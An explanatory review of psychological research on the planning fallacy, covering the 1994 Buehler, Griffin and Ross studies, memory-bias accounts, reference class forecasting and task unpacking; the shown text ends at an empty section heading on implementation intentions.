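# The planning fallacy: what experiments since Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) have found

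## What is the planning fallacy, and what did the 1994 studies find?

The planning fallacy is the tendency to make an optimistic forecast for a current task despite knowing that similar tasks have usually run late. For example, a student who has finished essay after essay on the last evening still expects to finish the next one days ahead of the deadline. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the pattern in the 1970s. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, three psychologists working in Canada, found little earlier research on it, and in 1994 they published five studies of it in everyday tasks. Lists of cognitive biases now routinely include it. In *Time's Influence*, Gülüm Taş, Maknoon and Rezaei (2026) count it among six biases that affect decisions about the future, and they found 25 empirical papers on it that met their criteria.

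A forecast that turns out too early is, by itself, an ordinary mistake. The planning fallacy is puzzling because people make such forecasts while believing that similar tasks usually take longer, and that belief should have corrected the forecast. In *Inside the Planning Fallacy*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (2002) therefore compare forecasts with both actual finishing times and people's own beliefs about how long such tasks usually take. The 1994 studies measure actual finishing times much more fully than they measure these beliefs.

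### The inside view and the outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) introduced the idea in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report on expert forecasting for the US Department of Defense that they published in 1979. They distinguished singular information, which concerns the case at hand, from distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For someone predicting the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely heavily on singular information, even when it is scanty and distributional information is readily available.

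Planning makes this worse because the planner uses singular information, working through the steps of this task, in this month, with these helpers. Kahneman and Tversky called that an "internal approach" and contrasted it with an "external" one, in which the planner treats the task as one of many and considers how long such tasks usually last. These are now called the inside view and the outside view. Dan Lovallo, who worked with Kahneman on business forecasting, recalled in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that he and Kahneman came up with the terms in about 1993. Their paper *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* attributes over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, which ties predictions to plans and scenarios.

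The inside view makes forecasts too early, and not just unreliable, because people underestimate how small risks add up. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of a building that opens on time only if deliveries arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each disturbance is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial. Ten independent hazards with a 5% chance each leave about a 40% chance that at least one occurs. Adding a margin for slippage seldom helps enough, because the adjusted figure stays too close to the original. The outside view avoids the problem because past completion times already include the delays caused by such disturbances, so the forecaster does not have to guess what will go wrong.

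This theory had little data behind it. Kahneman and Tversky mentioned the habits of scientists and writers, and a 1970 study in which engineers underestimated how long power-station repairs would take. They also noted that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it, which counts against wishful thinking as the whole explanation. But Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) pointed out in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* that the engineers' forecasts came from groups, which can be more extreme than individuals. Delays in famous public works, such as the Sydney Opera House, which opened ten years late, are also weak evidence, because the promoters of such schemes may understate time and cost on purpose to win approval. Ordinary tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, were better to study because nobody needs to win approval for them.

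### Completion time, task duration and two measures of error

Completion time is the number of days until a person finishes a task, including days spent on other things. Task duration is the working time alone. For example, an essay may need six hours of work but take nine days to finish.

The planning fallacy, as the 1994 studies tested it, concerns when people finish a task, not how many hours they work on it. People can accurately predict the hours a project will take and still finish it later than they expected. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, followed 125 people who completed a project of their own choosing, such as renovating a bathroom or writing performance reports. On average, they expected to finish 3.25 days before the deadline and finished 2.15 days before it, but they expected to work 17.39 hours and reported working 17.31. Individuals missed in both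 directions on hours, with no general tendency to underestimate them. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, likewise found no general optimism when they reviewed research on predictions of working time, although larger projects did tend to overrun.

A second distinction, between optimistic bias and absolute error, matters for interpreting almost every result in this field. Suppose a person predicts *p* days and takes *a* days, so that the error is *a* − *p*. The optimistic bias is the average of these errors, so early and late finishes can cancel out. The absolute error is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. If one task finishes two days late and another two days early, the absolute error is two days, but the bias is zero even though both predictions were wrong.

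The bias and the absolute error can also be used to separate lateness from earliness. Half their sum is the average lateness, counting early finishers as zero, and half their difference is the average earliness, counting late finishers as zero. When the two are nearly equal, almost all the error comes from people finishing late.

Correlation, which is separate from bias, measures whether people who predict longer times than others also take longer. If everyone took exactly twice as long as they predicted, the correlation would be perfect despite the large bias.

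### Study 1: honours theses

In their first study, Buehler and colleagues had an interviewer telephone 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo, all in the final semester of their honours thesis course. The interviewer asked them to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit their theses, and then to give a best-case date, for the smoothest run they could imagine, and a worst-case date, for the roughest. The course coordinator recorded each submission, so the outcomes did not depend on memory. The theses were already well advanced, which should have made the submission dates easier to predict.

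The students took an average of 55.5 days to finish, but the estimates they considered most accurate averaged 33.9 days. Only 29.7% finished by the date they had called most accurate. Only 48.7% finished by their worst-case date, which is striking because hardly anyone should overrun a date that already assumes the worst. The estimates they considered most accurate were also much closer to the best-case average of 27.4 days than to the worst-case average of 48.6, so they may have been assuming a smooth run and adding a few days.

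The averages leave out four students who had still not finished when the records stopped, two semesters after the survey. They rest on the other 33, so the true bias was larger than the 21.6 days that the paper reports. (The percentages do count the four, as people who missed their dates.)

Although the students' predictions were too early on average, predicted and actual times correlated at .77, so students who expected to need longer generally did.

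The worst-case dates reduced the bias from 21.6 days to 6.9, which was not statistically significant in a sample of this size, but they did not reduce the absolute error, which was 22.6 days for the best estimates and 23.2 for the worst-case dates. With the best estimates, practically nobody finished early, and the errors clustered near zero with a long tail of very late theses. (Skewed completion times could perhaps produce such a bias without any fault in people's reasoning, but that is a separate issue.) When asked to imagine the worst, some students named dates that were much too late while others remained much too hopeful, and these errors offset each other in the average.

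### Study 2: a week of ordinary tasks

A thesis is an unusual piece of work, and the students had no firm external deadline for theirs. They might also have named early dates to impress the interviewer, or said when they hoped to finish rather than when they expected to. Buehler and colleagues designed their second study to address these objections.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 104 undergraduates to each describe two tasks they intended to finish within the coming week. One was for a course, such as an essay or laboratory report, and the other was not, such as cleaning a flat or writing to a friend. The students predicted the date and time they would finish each task and rated their certainty of finishing by then as a percentage. A week later, they returned and reported what they had done. Almost half of the tasks were still unfinished, and the researchers telephoned at the end of the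 semester to ask about them.

Students expected to finish their academic projects in 5.8 days on average but took 10.7. They expected to finish their non-academic tasks in 5.0 days and took 9.2. They met their own forecasts for 37% of the academic projects and 43% of the other tasks. As with the theses, the average times understate the delay because they exclude tasks still unfinished when the researchers stopped asking, 6 academic and 16 non-academic. A weakness of the study is that students reported their own completion times. Buehler and colleagues accepted that risk so they could study a wide range of familiar tasks.

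To test whether students gave optimistic forecasts to look efficient, the researchers told one group that the study was about the accuracy of predictions and that the second session would collect actual completion times. The other group heard only that the researchers were interested in students' activities. If students were trying to look efficient, those who knew about the check should have given later dates, because missing a predicted date looks worse than predicting a later one. Their forecasts were just as biased as the other group's. This rules out the simplest version of the self-presentation explanation, but not every form of face-saving.

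The certainty ratings are evidence against the other objection, that students were only voicing hopes. On average, students were 74% sure they would finish their academic projects by the date they gave, but only about half that percentage did. People who privately doubt they will meet a date do not usually give themselves a three-in-four chance. The more confident students were also somewhat more likely to finish in time, which suggests the ratings had some predictive value.

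The 62 students whose academic project had an external deadline worked to that deadline, but made their predictions as though it hardly mattered. On average, the project was due in 12.9 days, and students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. Four in five met the deadline, while fewer than two in five finished by the time they had predicted. Deadlines correlated at .82 with actual completion times but at only .23 with predictions.

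Buehler and colleagues did not ask participants in either study about their own record, so the results show an optimistic bias but not that people hold it while knowing their earlier projects ran late. Their evidence for that knowledge was a classroom survey, in which students said they had finished an average of 68% of their previous projects later than expected. In Study 4, they had students recall past assignments to test directly how past experience relates to prediction.

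### Study 3: thinking aloud

People may know that they usually run late, so the third study examined what they think about while making a forecast. Each of 78 undergraduates sat alone with a tape recorder and said every thought aloud while filling in a questionnaire. They described a school project they planned to complete in the next two weeks, wrote down its deadline, and then predicted when they would finish.

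The bias was much smaller this time. The 70 students who had finished by the follow-up call, a week after the deadline, had predicted 6.0 days and taken 7.1. Only 44% of the full group finished by the time they had predicted, though on average they had been 84% certain that they would. Predictions now followed the deadlines closely, with a correlation of .87. Buehler and colleagues note that these students had written down the deadline before forecasting, whereas those in Study 2 reported it afterwards. That may well have reduced the bias, but the deadlines were also nearer. The gap between forecast and deadline averaged about two days here and seven in Study 2, so students who met their deadlines could not overrun their forecasts by as much.

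Two raters who did not know the hypotheses sorted the recorded thoughts into seven categories. Eleven recordings were inaudible, and the other 67 students produced 247 codable remarks. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for the project, such as "I'll start it Tuesday, get as much done as I can". Mentions of the deadline made up 15%, and possible obstacles made up 3%. Thoughts about the past made up 7%, nearly all of them about successes, with only 1% about previous problems.

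This closely matches the inside view that Kahneman and Tversky described, but the evidence that neglecting the past causes the bias is weaker than it looks. Buehler and colleagues expected students who thought about their history to forecast better, but they found no link between the content of the thoughts and the accuracy of the forecast. The proportion of thoughts about the past was .12 among students who finished in time and .05 among those who did not, a difference well within chance. With so few remarks about the past, the test had little power to detect a link. Deadlines also tracked the forecasts closely, yet students rarely mentioned them, perhaps because they seemed too obvious to mention to an experimenter who already knew them. People thinking aloud can therefore leave out something that is shaping their forecast, and they could leave out past experience in the same way.

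### Study 5: forecasting for someone else

If the inside view causes the planning fallacy, people who aren't doing the task should be less prone to it. In Study 5, 123 new students acted as observers and predicted when 41 participants from Study 4 would finish a computer tutorial. The tutorial took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer logged when each participant finished.

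Each observer learned the deadline, one participant's prediction, and a few facts about that participant. A third of the observers also read the thoughts the participant had written down while forecasting, another third read the participant's account of when he or she had finished similar assignments, and the rest read both.

The people doing the task predicted it would take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers also used the past far more often, with 48% mentioning the participant's history in their notes, compared with 2% of the participants. They gave the deadline more weight too. When it moved from one week to two, the observers' average forecast rose from 5.1 days to 11.7, and the participants' own rose from 3.6 to 7.4.

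Attention to the past explains only a small part of the observers' caution. Observers who saw the history predicted 8.8 days, or 8.7 if they also saw the plans, while those who saw only the plans still predicted 8.0. Most of the three-day gap between observers and participants must therefore have other causes. Observers may have paid more attention to possible obstacles, which they were about four times as likely as participants to mention. Their task may also have made them more cautious, since people who are given someone else's estimate and asked for their own will naturally look for reasons to doubt it.

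The observers were more cautious than the participants but not more accurate. Their forecasts were too late by 1.7 days on average, while the participants' were too early by 1.3 days. The observers' mean absolute error was 2.7 days, compared with 1.8 for the participants, but this difference was not statistically significant. Dividing the published averages into lateness and earliness, as described above, shows the same trade-off as the worst-case dates in Study 1, with less error from forecasts that were too early and more from forecasts that were too late.

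| Forecast | Optimistic bias (days) | Absolute error (days) | Average lateness | Average earliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, best estimate | 21.6 | 22.6 | 22.10 | 0.50 |
| Thesis, worst-case date | 6.9 | 23.2 | 15.05 | 8.15 |
| Computer task, own forecast | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.55 | 0.25 |
| Computer task, observer's forecast | −1.7 | 2.7 | 0.50 | 2.20 |

In both pairs, the more cautious forecast reduces lateness but adds at least as much earliness. It doesn't help someone who needs to know the actual finishing day, but it may suit someone who only wants to avoid missing a promised date, since about two thirds of the participants finished by the date their observers gave.

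The observers predicted too late a finish partly because they relied on the participants' past record, which was a poor guide to this task. Participants remembered finishing similar assignments about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial considerably earlier than that. Buehler and colleagues therefore do not expect observers always to be too pessimistic. When someone takes longer than their record suggests, an observer who relies on that record will also predict too early a finish.

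## Why do people set aside their own past completion times, and does recalling them help?

Buehler, Griffin and Ross proposed three reasons why people who know their own record leave it out of a forecast. First, predicting turns attention to the future, so the past may never come to mind. Second, people who do think of the past have to decide which tasks resemble the current one. A history essay could be compared with other essays, other history assignments or everything else due in a busy month. Third, people may explain an earlier delay in a way that makes it seem irrelevant. In their example, an academic blames a weekend of unfinished work on visiting in-laws, and expects to get everything done this weekend because the in-laws are away.

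Such explanations can all be true and still mislead people into expecting no delay next time. If a different accident delays each task, something other than the in-laws will delay the academic's next one.

The three reasons also imply different remedies. A simple reminder should help people who don't think about the past, but it won't help people who remember a delay and consider it irrelevant.

### How people explain their own lateness

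In Study 3, after making their forecasts, students described and explained a time when they had finished a similar project later than expected and a time when a friend had done so. Four raters scored the explanations on seven-point scales. For the 60 students with usable answers, the raters judged the causes given for their own delays to be more temporary than those given for a friend's (4.71 against 3.81) and more specific to the one project (4.22 against 3.61). Students also blamed outside circumstances somewhat more for their own delays (3.40 against 2.92), but this difference was just short of statistical significance.

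The students chose which delays to describe, so they may have picked unusual ones and explained them accurately. Study 4 avoided this problem by having everyone explain why they had finished the same computer tutorial when they did. Compared with students who finished on time, those who finished later than predicted rated the cause as more temporary (4.5 against 3.0) and more specific (4.2 against 3.1), but not reliably more external.

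That comparison has its own selection problem, because people weren't randomly assigned to finish late or on time. Buehler and colleagues point out that people with stable lives may finish on time and correctly attribute this to stable causes. In both studies, students also gave their explanations after making their forecasts. The results are therefore consistent with people explaining away lateness, but they don't show that doing so makes the next forecast too early.

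### Study 4: recalling the past and connecting it to the present

Study 4 tested whether reminders work. The researchers randomly assigned the 123 students who were to complete the tutorial to three groups.

The control group only predicted when they would finish the tutorial. The recall group first reported how often they had finished past short assignments at different times, from four or more days before the deadline to four or more days after it, and summarised when they typically finished. They then made their predictions, with instructions to keep this experience in mind. A third group did the same recall exercise, then worked out the date on which they would finish the tutorial if they finished as far ahead of the deadline as usual. Before making their own forecast, they also described a plausible way, based on past experience, that they might end up finishing on that date.

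| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Optimistic bias | Absolute error | Average lateness | Average earliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.55 | 0.25 |
| Recall | 5.3 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Recall and connect | 7.0 | 7.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

Recall alone had almost no effect on forecasts. Students across the study said they typically finished about 1.3 days before a deadline, yet the recall group predicted finishing about five days before the study's deadline. Friesdorf (2020), in *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a doctoral dissertation that Buehler supervised, cites a similar null result from a 2003 paper by Buehler and Griffin.

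Connecting the past to the present led students to make later forecasts, and 60% of that group finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 38% of the recall group and 29% of the control group. But the evidence is modest, with only about 40 students in each group. The difference in forecasts had a p-value just under .04 against the control group and just under .05 against the recall group, and effects that close to the usual threshold often fail to replicate.

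The later forecasts were also no more accurate. The extra steps reduced lateness by about half a day but increased earliness by slightly more, so absolute error barely differed between the groups. Forecasts correlated with outcomes at .75 in the recall-and-connect group and about .60 in the others, but the difference was not significant.

It is also unclear whether students' past experience contributed to the improvement in bias. Their typical finishing times did not correlate with their forecasts in any group, and only one in eight of the recall-and-connect group mentioned past experience when listing their thoughts. Buehler and colleagues suggest that the exercise may have persuaded students that something unforeseen would slow them down, or prompted them to add a margin. Describing a slower course of events may also have been enough by itself. The study could not test this because it had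 no group that imagined a slow scenario without consulting their own past.

If the students in Study 5 had simply copied their remembered completion times, their average forecast would have been around day nine, more than two days too late. The observers were misled by the same information. The students' remembered habits also correlated only weakly (.19) with their individual finishing times. The outside view depends on comparable past tasks, and an hour-long tutorial for a psychology experiment may not have been much like the students' usual assignments. Buehler and colleagues concluded that they had no compelling evidence that people can use memories of their own performance to forecast more accurately.

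### Do people misremember how long tasks took?

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people do consult the past when they forecast, but remember tasks as taking less time than they did. If so, asking people to recall their past completion times would do little good, because their memories are wrong. They would need a record of the actual times.

If the memory account is right, errors in remembering how long tasks took should match errors in predicting how long they will take. In two experiments, Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, found that experience with a task and the delay before estimating it affected remembered and predicted durations in the same way. The tendency to underestimate also disappeared when the task was new. The memory account explains this more easily than the inside view does, because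 newcomers have no memories of the task to mislead them but can still make hopeful plans. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) tested tasks of 1 to 15 minutes and found that people underestimated the longer tasks and overestimated those under two minutes, in both memory and prediction.

According to Friesdorf, Buehler's side replies that Roy and his colleagues mostly studied how long tasks take, while Buehler and his colleagues studied when people finish them. Someone may misjudge the hours an essay took and still remember handing it in at the last minute. Friesdorf adds that people, when asked, often admit they finished earlier projects later than predicted.

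This limits how far the memory account applies, but doesn't refute it for task duration. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told students how long they had actually taken on an earlier task before asking them to predict how long a similar one would take. The tasks included counting paper and writing an essay. The students' predictions improved, as the memory account predicts. But the inside view could also explain the improvement, because the true duration gave students information about the past that they could use directly.

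In *The Effects of Previous Misestimation of Task Duration on Estimating Future Task Duration*, König, Wirz and colleagues tested whether people need to know how long an earlier task really took to predict the next one better. They had 63 students at a Swiss university assemble a Lego bird of prey and colour in a dinosaur, in either order and without a watch. All the students predicted how long each task would take before starting it, but only half also estimated, after the first task, how long it had taken. That half underestimated the second task less, although nobody had told them the true duration of the first task and the second was too different for them to reuse their estimate. König and colleagues think these students learned from noticing that their first prediction had been too low.

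In a trial run of the Lego task, the 19 participants predicted they would take 16.7 minutes on average, took 25.3, and afterwards remembered taking 22.6. The remembered times were too short by about a third as much as the predictions, which gives a rough idea of how much memory errors might contribute to underprediction. Memories may become less accurate after weeks or months, so these errors could account for a larger share in ordinary life.

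König and colleagues also describe evidence for a third account, in which people start from an earlier duration and adjust it too little for the new task. In one experiment, people who had first seen a short duration underestimated how long a catalogue search would take, while those who had seen a long one overestimated it. So past durations can influence a forecast without improving it.

### Friesdorf's reminders

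Study 4 had asked students when they finished relative to deadlines. Someone who remembers always finishing a day before the deadline might take that as a sign of reliability. Friesdorf suspected that people would learn more from recalling when they finished relative to their own predictions, because that comparison shows how accurate their predictions were.

In her first study, 186 students predicted when they would finish an upcoming project. Half first reported how their past finishing times had compared with their predictions, and the other half reported this afterwards. Among the 163 students whose projects had deadlines, those who recalled the past first predicted finishing in 12.1 days, while the others predicted 11.7 days, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

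Friesdorf then tried to strengthen the belief itself. In Study 2, half of 169 students read a mock magazine article that explained the planning fallacy and described real research on it. All of them then imagined a 12-page report due in 14 days and predicted when either they or a typical student would finish it. Students understood the article well enough to apply it to other people, since it raised the average forecast for a typical student from 10.0 days to 11.9. But the average forecast for their own reports was 10.5 days with or without the article.

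### Reference class forecasting for personal projects

Since reminders failed, Friesdorf tried reference class forecasting, a set procedure for taking the outside view. Planners already used it for large construction projects. The forecaster lists similar past projects, summarises their outcomes and bases the forecast on the summary. Ordinary people rarely keep such records, so Friesdorf's participants recalled five or six similar projects and when they had finished each one. In the fullest version, participants made a first forecast, recalled how much earlier or later than predicted they had finished past projects, and saw the average difference. Friesdorf then told them to use this average in a final forecast unless they had better information.

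In Study 3, with 222 students, the control group predicted finishing 2.05 days before the deadline, and the group using this procedure predicted 1.17 days. Students who used a version that compared past projects with deadlines instead of predictions predicted 1.70 days, which was not reliably different from the control group. Only 114 students supplied a usable finishing date, and among them the reduction in bias was not statistically significant.

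Study 4, which recruited 285 American adults online, appears more successful. On average, the control group reported finishing 1.28 days later than predicted, while the group using the procedure reported finishing 0.47 days earlier than predicted. But the change in forecasts accounts for less than half of that difference. The group using the procedure also reported finishing a day earlier than the control group, which Friesdorf had not expected and could not explain. These participants recalled finishing past projects an average of 0.77 days before their predictions. Following that record should have given them earlier forecasts, yet they made later ones. The instructions used finishing late as their example, so participants may have been responding to that hint.

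Study 5 would have tested which parts of the procedure matter, but a programming error lost the forecasts of two of its four reference class groups, including the group that used the full procedure. Forecasts in the two remaining groups were only marginally later than those in the control groups.

Friesdorf repeated the design in Study 6 with 484 American adults. One of the two control groups forecast twice, to test whether simply being asked again leads people to reconsider. Their average forecast barely changed, from 1.34 days before the deadline to 1.31. Among people who used the full procedure between forecasts, the average moved from 1.67 to 0.50. All four reference class groups predicted later completion than the control group that forecast once, and three of the four predicted later completion than the group that forecast twice. But none of the four differed significantly in bias from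 the group that forecast twice, so the evidence that the procedure does more than a second question is weaker for bias than for forecasts.

Reference class forecasting led people to predict later finishing times in three of the four studies, but it did not reliably strengthen the correlation between predicted and actual finishing times. In Study 6, that correlation was .44 in the control group that predicted once, only .09 in the group that used the full procedure, and between .33 and .50 in the other groups. The correlations were somewhat higher with the procedure than without it in Study 4, but not in Study 5.

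Two other results suggest that participants were adding a general margin instead of calculating from their own history. Showing them their average made no difference in Study 6, although the method is supposed to depend on it. Their remembered record was also almost unrelated to when they finished the new project, so even careful use of it could not have helped much. Friesdorf describes the likely process as a blunt adjustment. This may still help someone who habitually runs late, but someone who is usually on time would make the same adjustment towards a later date.

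### Do people believe that they run late?

In the 1994 classroom survey, students reported finishing 68% of their projects late. This is weak evidence that people know they run late, because the paper gives neither the number of students nor the wording of the question. Students in Friesdorf's first study reported being late much less often. They said they finished late 36% of the time, on time 39% and early 25%. Students in her Study 2 who had not read the article gave similar figures, with 40% late. Friesdorf offered "accurate" as an explicit answer, so students may have counted some small delays as on time.

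The answers were also inconsistent when people recalled particular projects. On average, they remembered finishing 0.65 days later than they had predicted in Study 3 and 0.25 days later in Study 6, but 0.77 days earlier in Study 4 and 0.27 days earlier in Study 5.

What people remember also seems to depend on when they are asked. In Study 5, the control groups recalled past projects after making a forecast, and they remembered finishing about a day earlier than predicted. The groups that recalled the past first remembered finishing slightly late. Making a hopeful forecast may lead people to remember past projects as having gone better than they did, or the instruction to use the past for accuracy may have led people to report more lateness. Friesdorf saw little sign of memory bias in the groups that used her procedure, since the prediction errors they remembered were mostly close to their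 errors on the new project. But people in Study 5 who made a single forecast remembered finishing early and then finished the new project late, which looks more like the error that Roy and colleagues described.

People who remember finishing on time are being consistent when they expect to do so again. Their forecasts may be too early, but the planning fallacy is puzzling because people make such forecasts while knowing that they usually finish late. These people don't believe that about themselves, so a reminder of the past gives them no reason to change their forecasts. This cannot fully explain why reminders fail, though. Friesdorf's first study tested whether recalling the past had more effect on students who believed more strongly that they ran late, and found that it did not.

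## Does it help to break a task into parts, or to decide when and where to work?

Recalling past tasks and reference class forecasting both direct attention away from the plan for the current task. Other researchers have tried to improve the plan instead. Unpacking a task, or listing its parts before estimating how long the whole will take, should make the plan more complete. Forming an implementation intention, or deciding in advance when, where and how to act, should make people more likely to follow the plan.

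### Why listing the parts should lengthen an estimate

The case for unpacking comes from support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. According to the theory, people judge how likely something is by the strength of the evidence, or support, that comes to mind for it. If *s*(A) is the support for one possibility and *s*(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

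Support depends on how a question describes an event, even when the event itself is the same. Xiao (2025), in *Essays on the Consumer Journey of Goal Planning and Goal Pursuit*, gives Tversky and Koehler's example of death from natural causes. People thought it more likely when the question mentioned "heart disease, cancer, or some other natural cause". Both descriptions cover the same deaths, but the longer one brings up causes that people might have overlooked. If A consists of two parts, the theory predicts:

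*s*(A) ≤ *s*(A₁ or A₂) ≤ *s*(A₁) + *s*(A₂)

People therefore give a category more weight when its parts are listed than when they judge it as a whole, and judging each part separately can raise the total further.

Kruger and Evans (2004), in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*, applied this idea to time. Someone estimating how long Christmas shopping will take may think of a few close relatives and forget the cousins. A list of names should bring the cousins to mind and lengthen the estimate. Applying the idea to time relies on an analogy with probability judgment and doesn't follow strictly from the theory, because the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100% and hours have no such limit.

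### Listing the parts and adding them up

Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed the people they were buying for gave longer estimates than those who answered directly. Kruger and Evans found similar effects for formatting a document, preparing a meal and getting ready for a date.

The date was imaginary, so that experiment could only show a change in estimates. For meal preparation and formatting, Xiao reports that unpacking lengthened the estimates but had no effect on how long the work took, so it reduced the optimistic bias. Those estimates were of how long the work would take, though, whereas the shopping question was about when it would be finished. A list of formatting steps can remind someone of work they had forgotten, but not necessarily of the other things that will keep them from starting.

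Unpacking lengthened time estimates for formatting a document that needed four kinds of change, but had no significant effect when the document needed only two. This fits the explanation that unpacking works by reminding people of steps they would otherwise overlook, since a simpler task has fewer steps to overlook.

Forsyth and Burt (2008), in *Allocating Time to Future Tasks*, had people estimate the parts of a task separately, then added up the estimates. In all three experiments, the sum was larger than the time people allowed for the same work as a single task. They called this the segmentation effect. It probably doesn't come from rounding, even though someone who rounds three short jobs up to five minutes each adds more time than someone who rounds once. The effect remained when participants marked a position on a time line instead of giving a number.

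In two experiments, estimating tasks separately and adding up the estimates gave a longer total than a single estimate for all of them, but the total was more accurate only in the second experiment. The first used six small office tasks, such as delivering letters, making phone calls and proofreading. One group gave a single estimate for the first three tasks and separate estimates for the last three, and another group did the reverse. People tended to overestimate how long these tasks would take. Their single estimates were 2% and 5% too high for the two sets, and their summed estimates were 9% and 10% too high. In the second experiment, people tended to underestimate. Their single estimates were 13% and 26% too low, compared with 0% and 8% for the sums.

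### Why unpacking sometimes has no effect

Several attempts to reduce the planning fallacy by unpacking tasks have failed. Wiese and colleagues cite Byram (1997) and Connolly and Dean (1997), who found similar strategies ineffective. Connolly and Dean studied the effort needed to write software, which is an obvious thing to estimate by dividing a project into parts. Huang (2021) randomly assigned Amazon Turk workers to two surveys, one of which asked them to unpack a to-do list. The workers given that survey did unpack the list, but this did not significantly reduce the planning fallacy.

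One possible reason is that the effect depends on which parts people think about. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, by Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, starts from an exception to support theory. People thought death from disease was less likely when the question mentioned pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, even though it also included "any other disease". The unusual examples seem to have focused people on those diseases instead of reminding them of others. If the same happens with time estimates, mentioning a quick, unusual step should shorten them.

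Hadjichristidis and his colleagues tested this with 152 Italian students, who estimated how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. The average estimate was 8.5 minutes when the question mentioned no steps, 6.2 minutes when it mentioned italics and boldface, and 12.7 minutes when it mentioned special phonetic characters, which take longer to insert. After adjustment for computer skills, only the reduction was statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence that unpacking a task can shorten an estimate than that it can lengthen one.

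The position of a step in the task may matter too. In a second experiment, 101 students imagined coming home from a jog at noon with a date at seven, and estimated how long they would take to get ready. The question mentioned either the first step (taking off their jogging clothes), the last step (putting on the clothes they had chosen) or no step. With men and women weighted equally, the average estimates were 74 minutes with the first step, 58 with no step and 49 with the last. Only the difference between the first and last steps was significant. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think that people imagine activities more fully when they still lie ahead, so starting from the last step leads people to skim over the rest. In a follow-up with 67 people, those who read about the first step reported picturing the task more.

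Mentioning ordinary steps, such as showering and getting dressed, made no reliable difference to the estimates of another 125 students. This is hard to reconcile with Kruger and Evans's results, because people who write their own lists will mostly include ordinary steps. Perhaps writing a full list makes people think beyond the first steps that come to mind, whereas reading one or two familiar examples does not. Hadjichristidis and colleagues did not test lists that people wrote themselves, and they measured only estimates, so we can't tell from their experiments which versions would have led to more accurate estimates.

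Researchers have proposed other conditions as well:

- **Distance in time.** Moher, in *Tempering optimistic bias in temporal predictions*, found in five studies that unpacking had a weaker effect on tasks in the distant future. Moher attributes this to people thinking about distant tasks more abstractly, which makes the steps harder to bring to mind.
- **The kind of uncertainty.** Carney (2023) reports that unpacking lengthened estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance and not from a lack of knowledge.
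- **Pleasantness.** Claire Tsai and Min Zhao ran three experiments with 500 participants, which Rotman School of Management (2011) summarises. Breaking down a pleasant activity increased the time people expected to spend on it, but breaking down an unpleasant one reduced it.

If the last result extends to chores and coursework, unpacking may shorten estimates for the tasks people most want to put off. But with this many conditions, almost any result can be explained after the fact. A more convincing test would be to predict from these conditions which tasks unpacking will help with, and then measure how long those tasks take.

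### When a longer estimate is a better one

A method that lengthens every estimate will reduce optimistic bias wherever people underestimate. Kruger and Evans could not tell whether unpacking did more than lengthen estimates, because their participants' estimates were already too short. *Bigger Not Better* (Peetz, Buehler and colleagues) examined the question using predictions of spending instead of time. People tend to underestimate their spending for a week, but they predict their spending on a particular event fairly well.

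In the most direct comparison, students predicted how much they would spend, either over the coming week or on an event that week, such as a dinner or concert. Some first listed what they expected to buy. The table gives average amounts.

| Prediction | Predicted spending | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|
| Week, no list | 112 | 150 |
| Week, with list | 179 | 180 |
| Event, no list | 48 | 51 |
| Event, with list | 105 | 80 |

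When people listed their purchases, they no longer underestimated their spending for the week, but they overestimated it for the event. The same pattern appeared in separate studies of a week, a weekend and a holiday. Some groups had only about 20 members, and the overestimates were fairly small relative to how much people varied, so their exact sizes are uncertain. But listing raised predictions in every comparison, whether or not they were too low without it.

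The lists were not very accurate. In the first study, students bought about half of the items they had listed, and about half of what they bought was not on the list. In longer lists, purchases that never happened seem to have made up for forgotten ones. Listing also did not consistently help to distinguish big spenders from small ones. For the weekend, the correlation between predicted and actual spending was .80 without a list and .19 with one.

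Peetz and colleagues studied money, so their results don't directly apply to time. But Forsyth and Burt found the same pattern with office tasks, and in principle any procedure that only raises estimates should produce it. Before using unpacking, a forecaster needs a reason to think the first estimate was too short. That reason will usually come from past tasks, so unpacking doesn't remove the need for the outside view.

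Dividing up work can also lead people to take on more of it. Xiao asked people how many Italian words they wanted to learn that day. Those who gave one number chose 4.5 words on average, while those who gave separate numbers for greetings, foods and locations chose 8.6 in total. In another study, people could earn a small bonus for each dot-counting task they planned to complete. Those who gave one number planned 35 tasks, and those who gave separate numbers for red, blue and green dots planned 60, but the two groups expected their plans to take about the same effort. When Xiao let participants carry out their plans, those who gave separate numbers for each category planned more but did not complete more.

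Xiao's participants divided similar work into categories, whereas Kruger and Evans's listed the different steps of one job. Listing steps can reveal forgotten work, but dividing work into small quotas may only make it look easier. Someone planning a month of reports could do either, by listing what each report requires or by setting how many to finish each week.

### Deciding when and where to work

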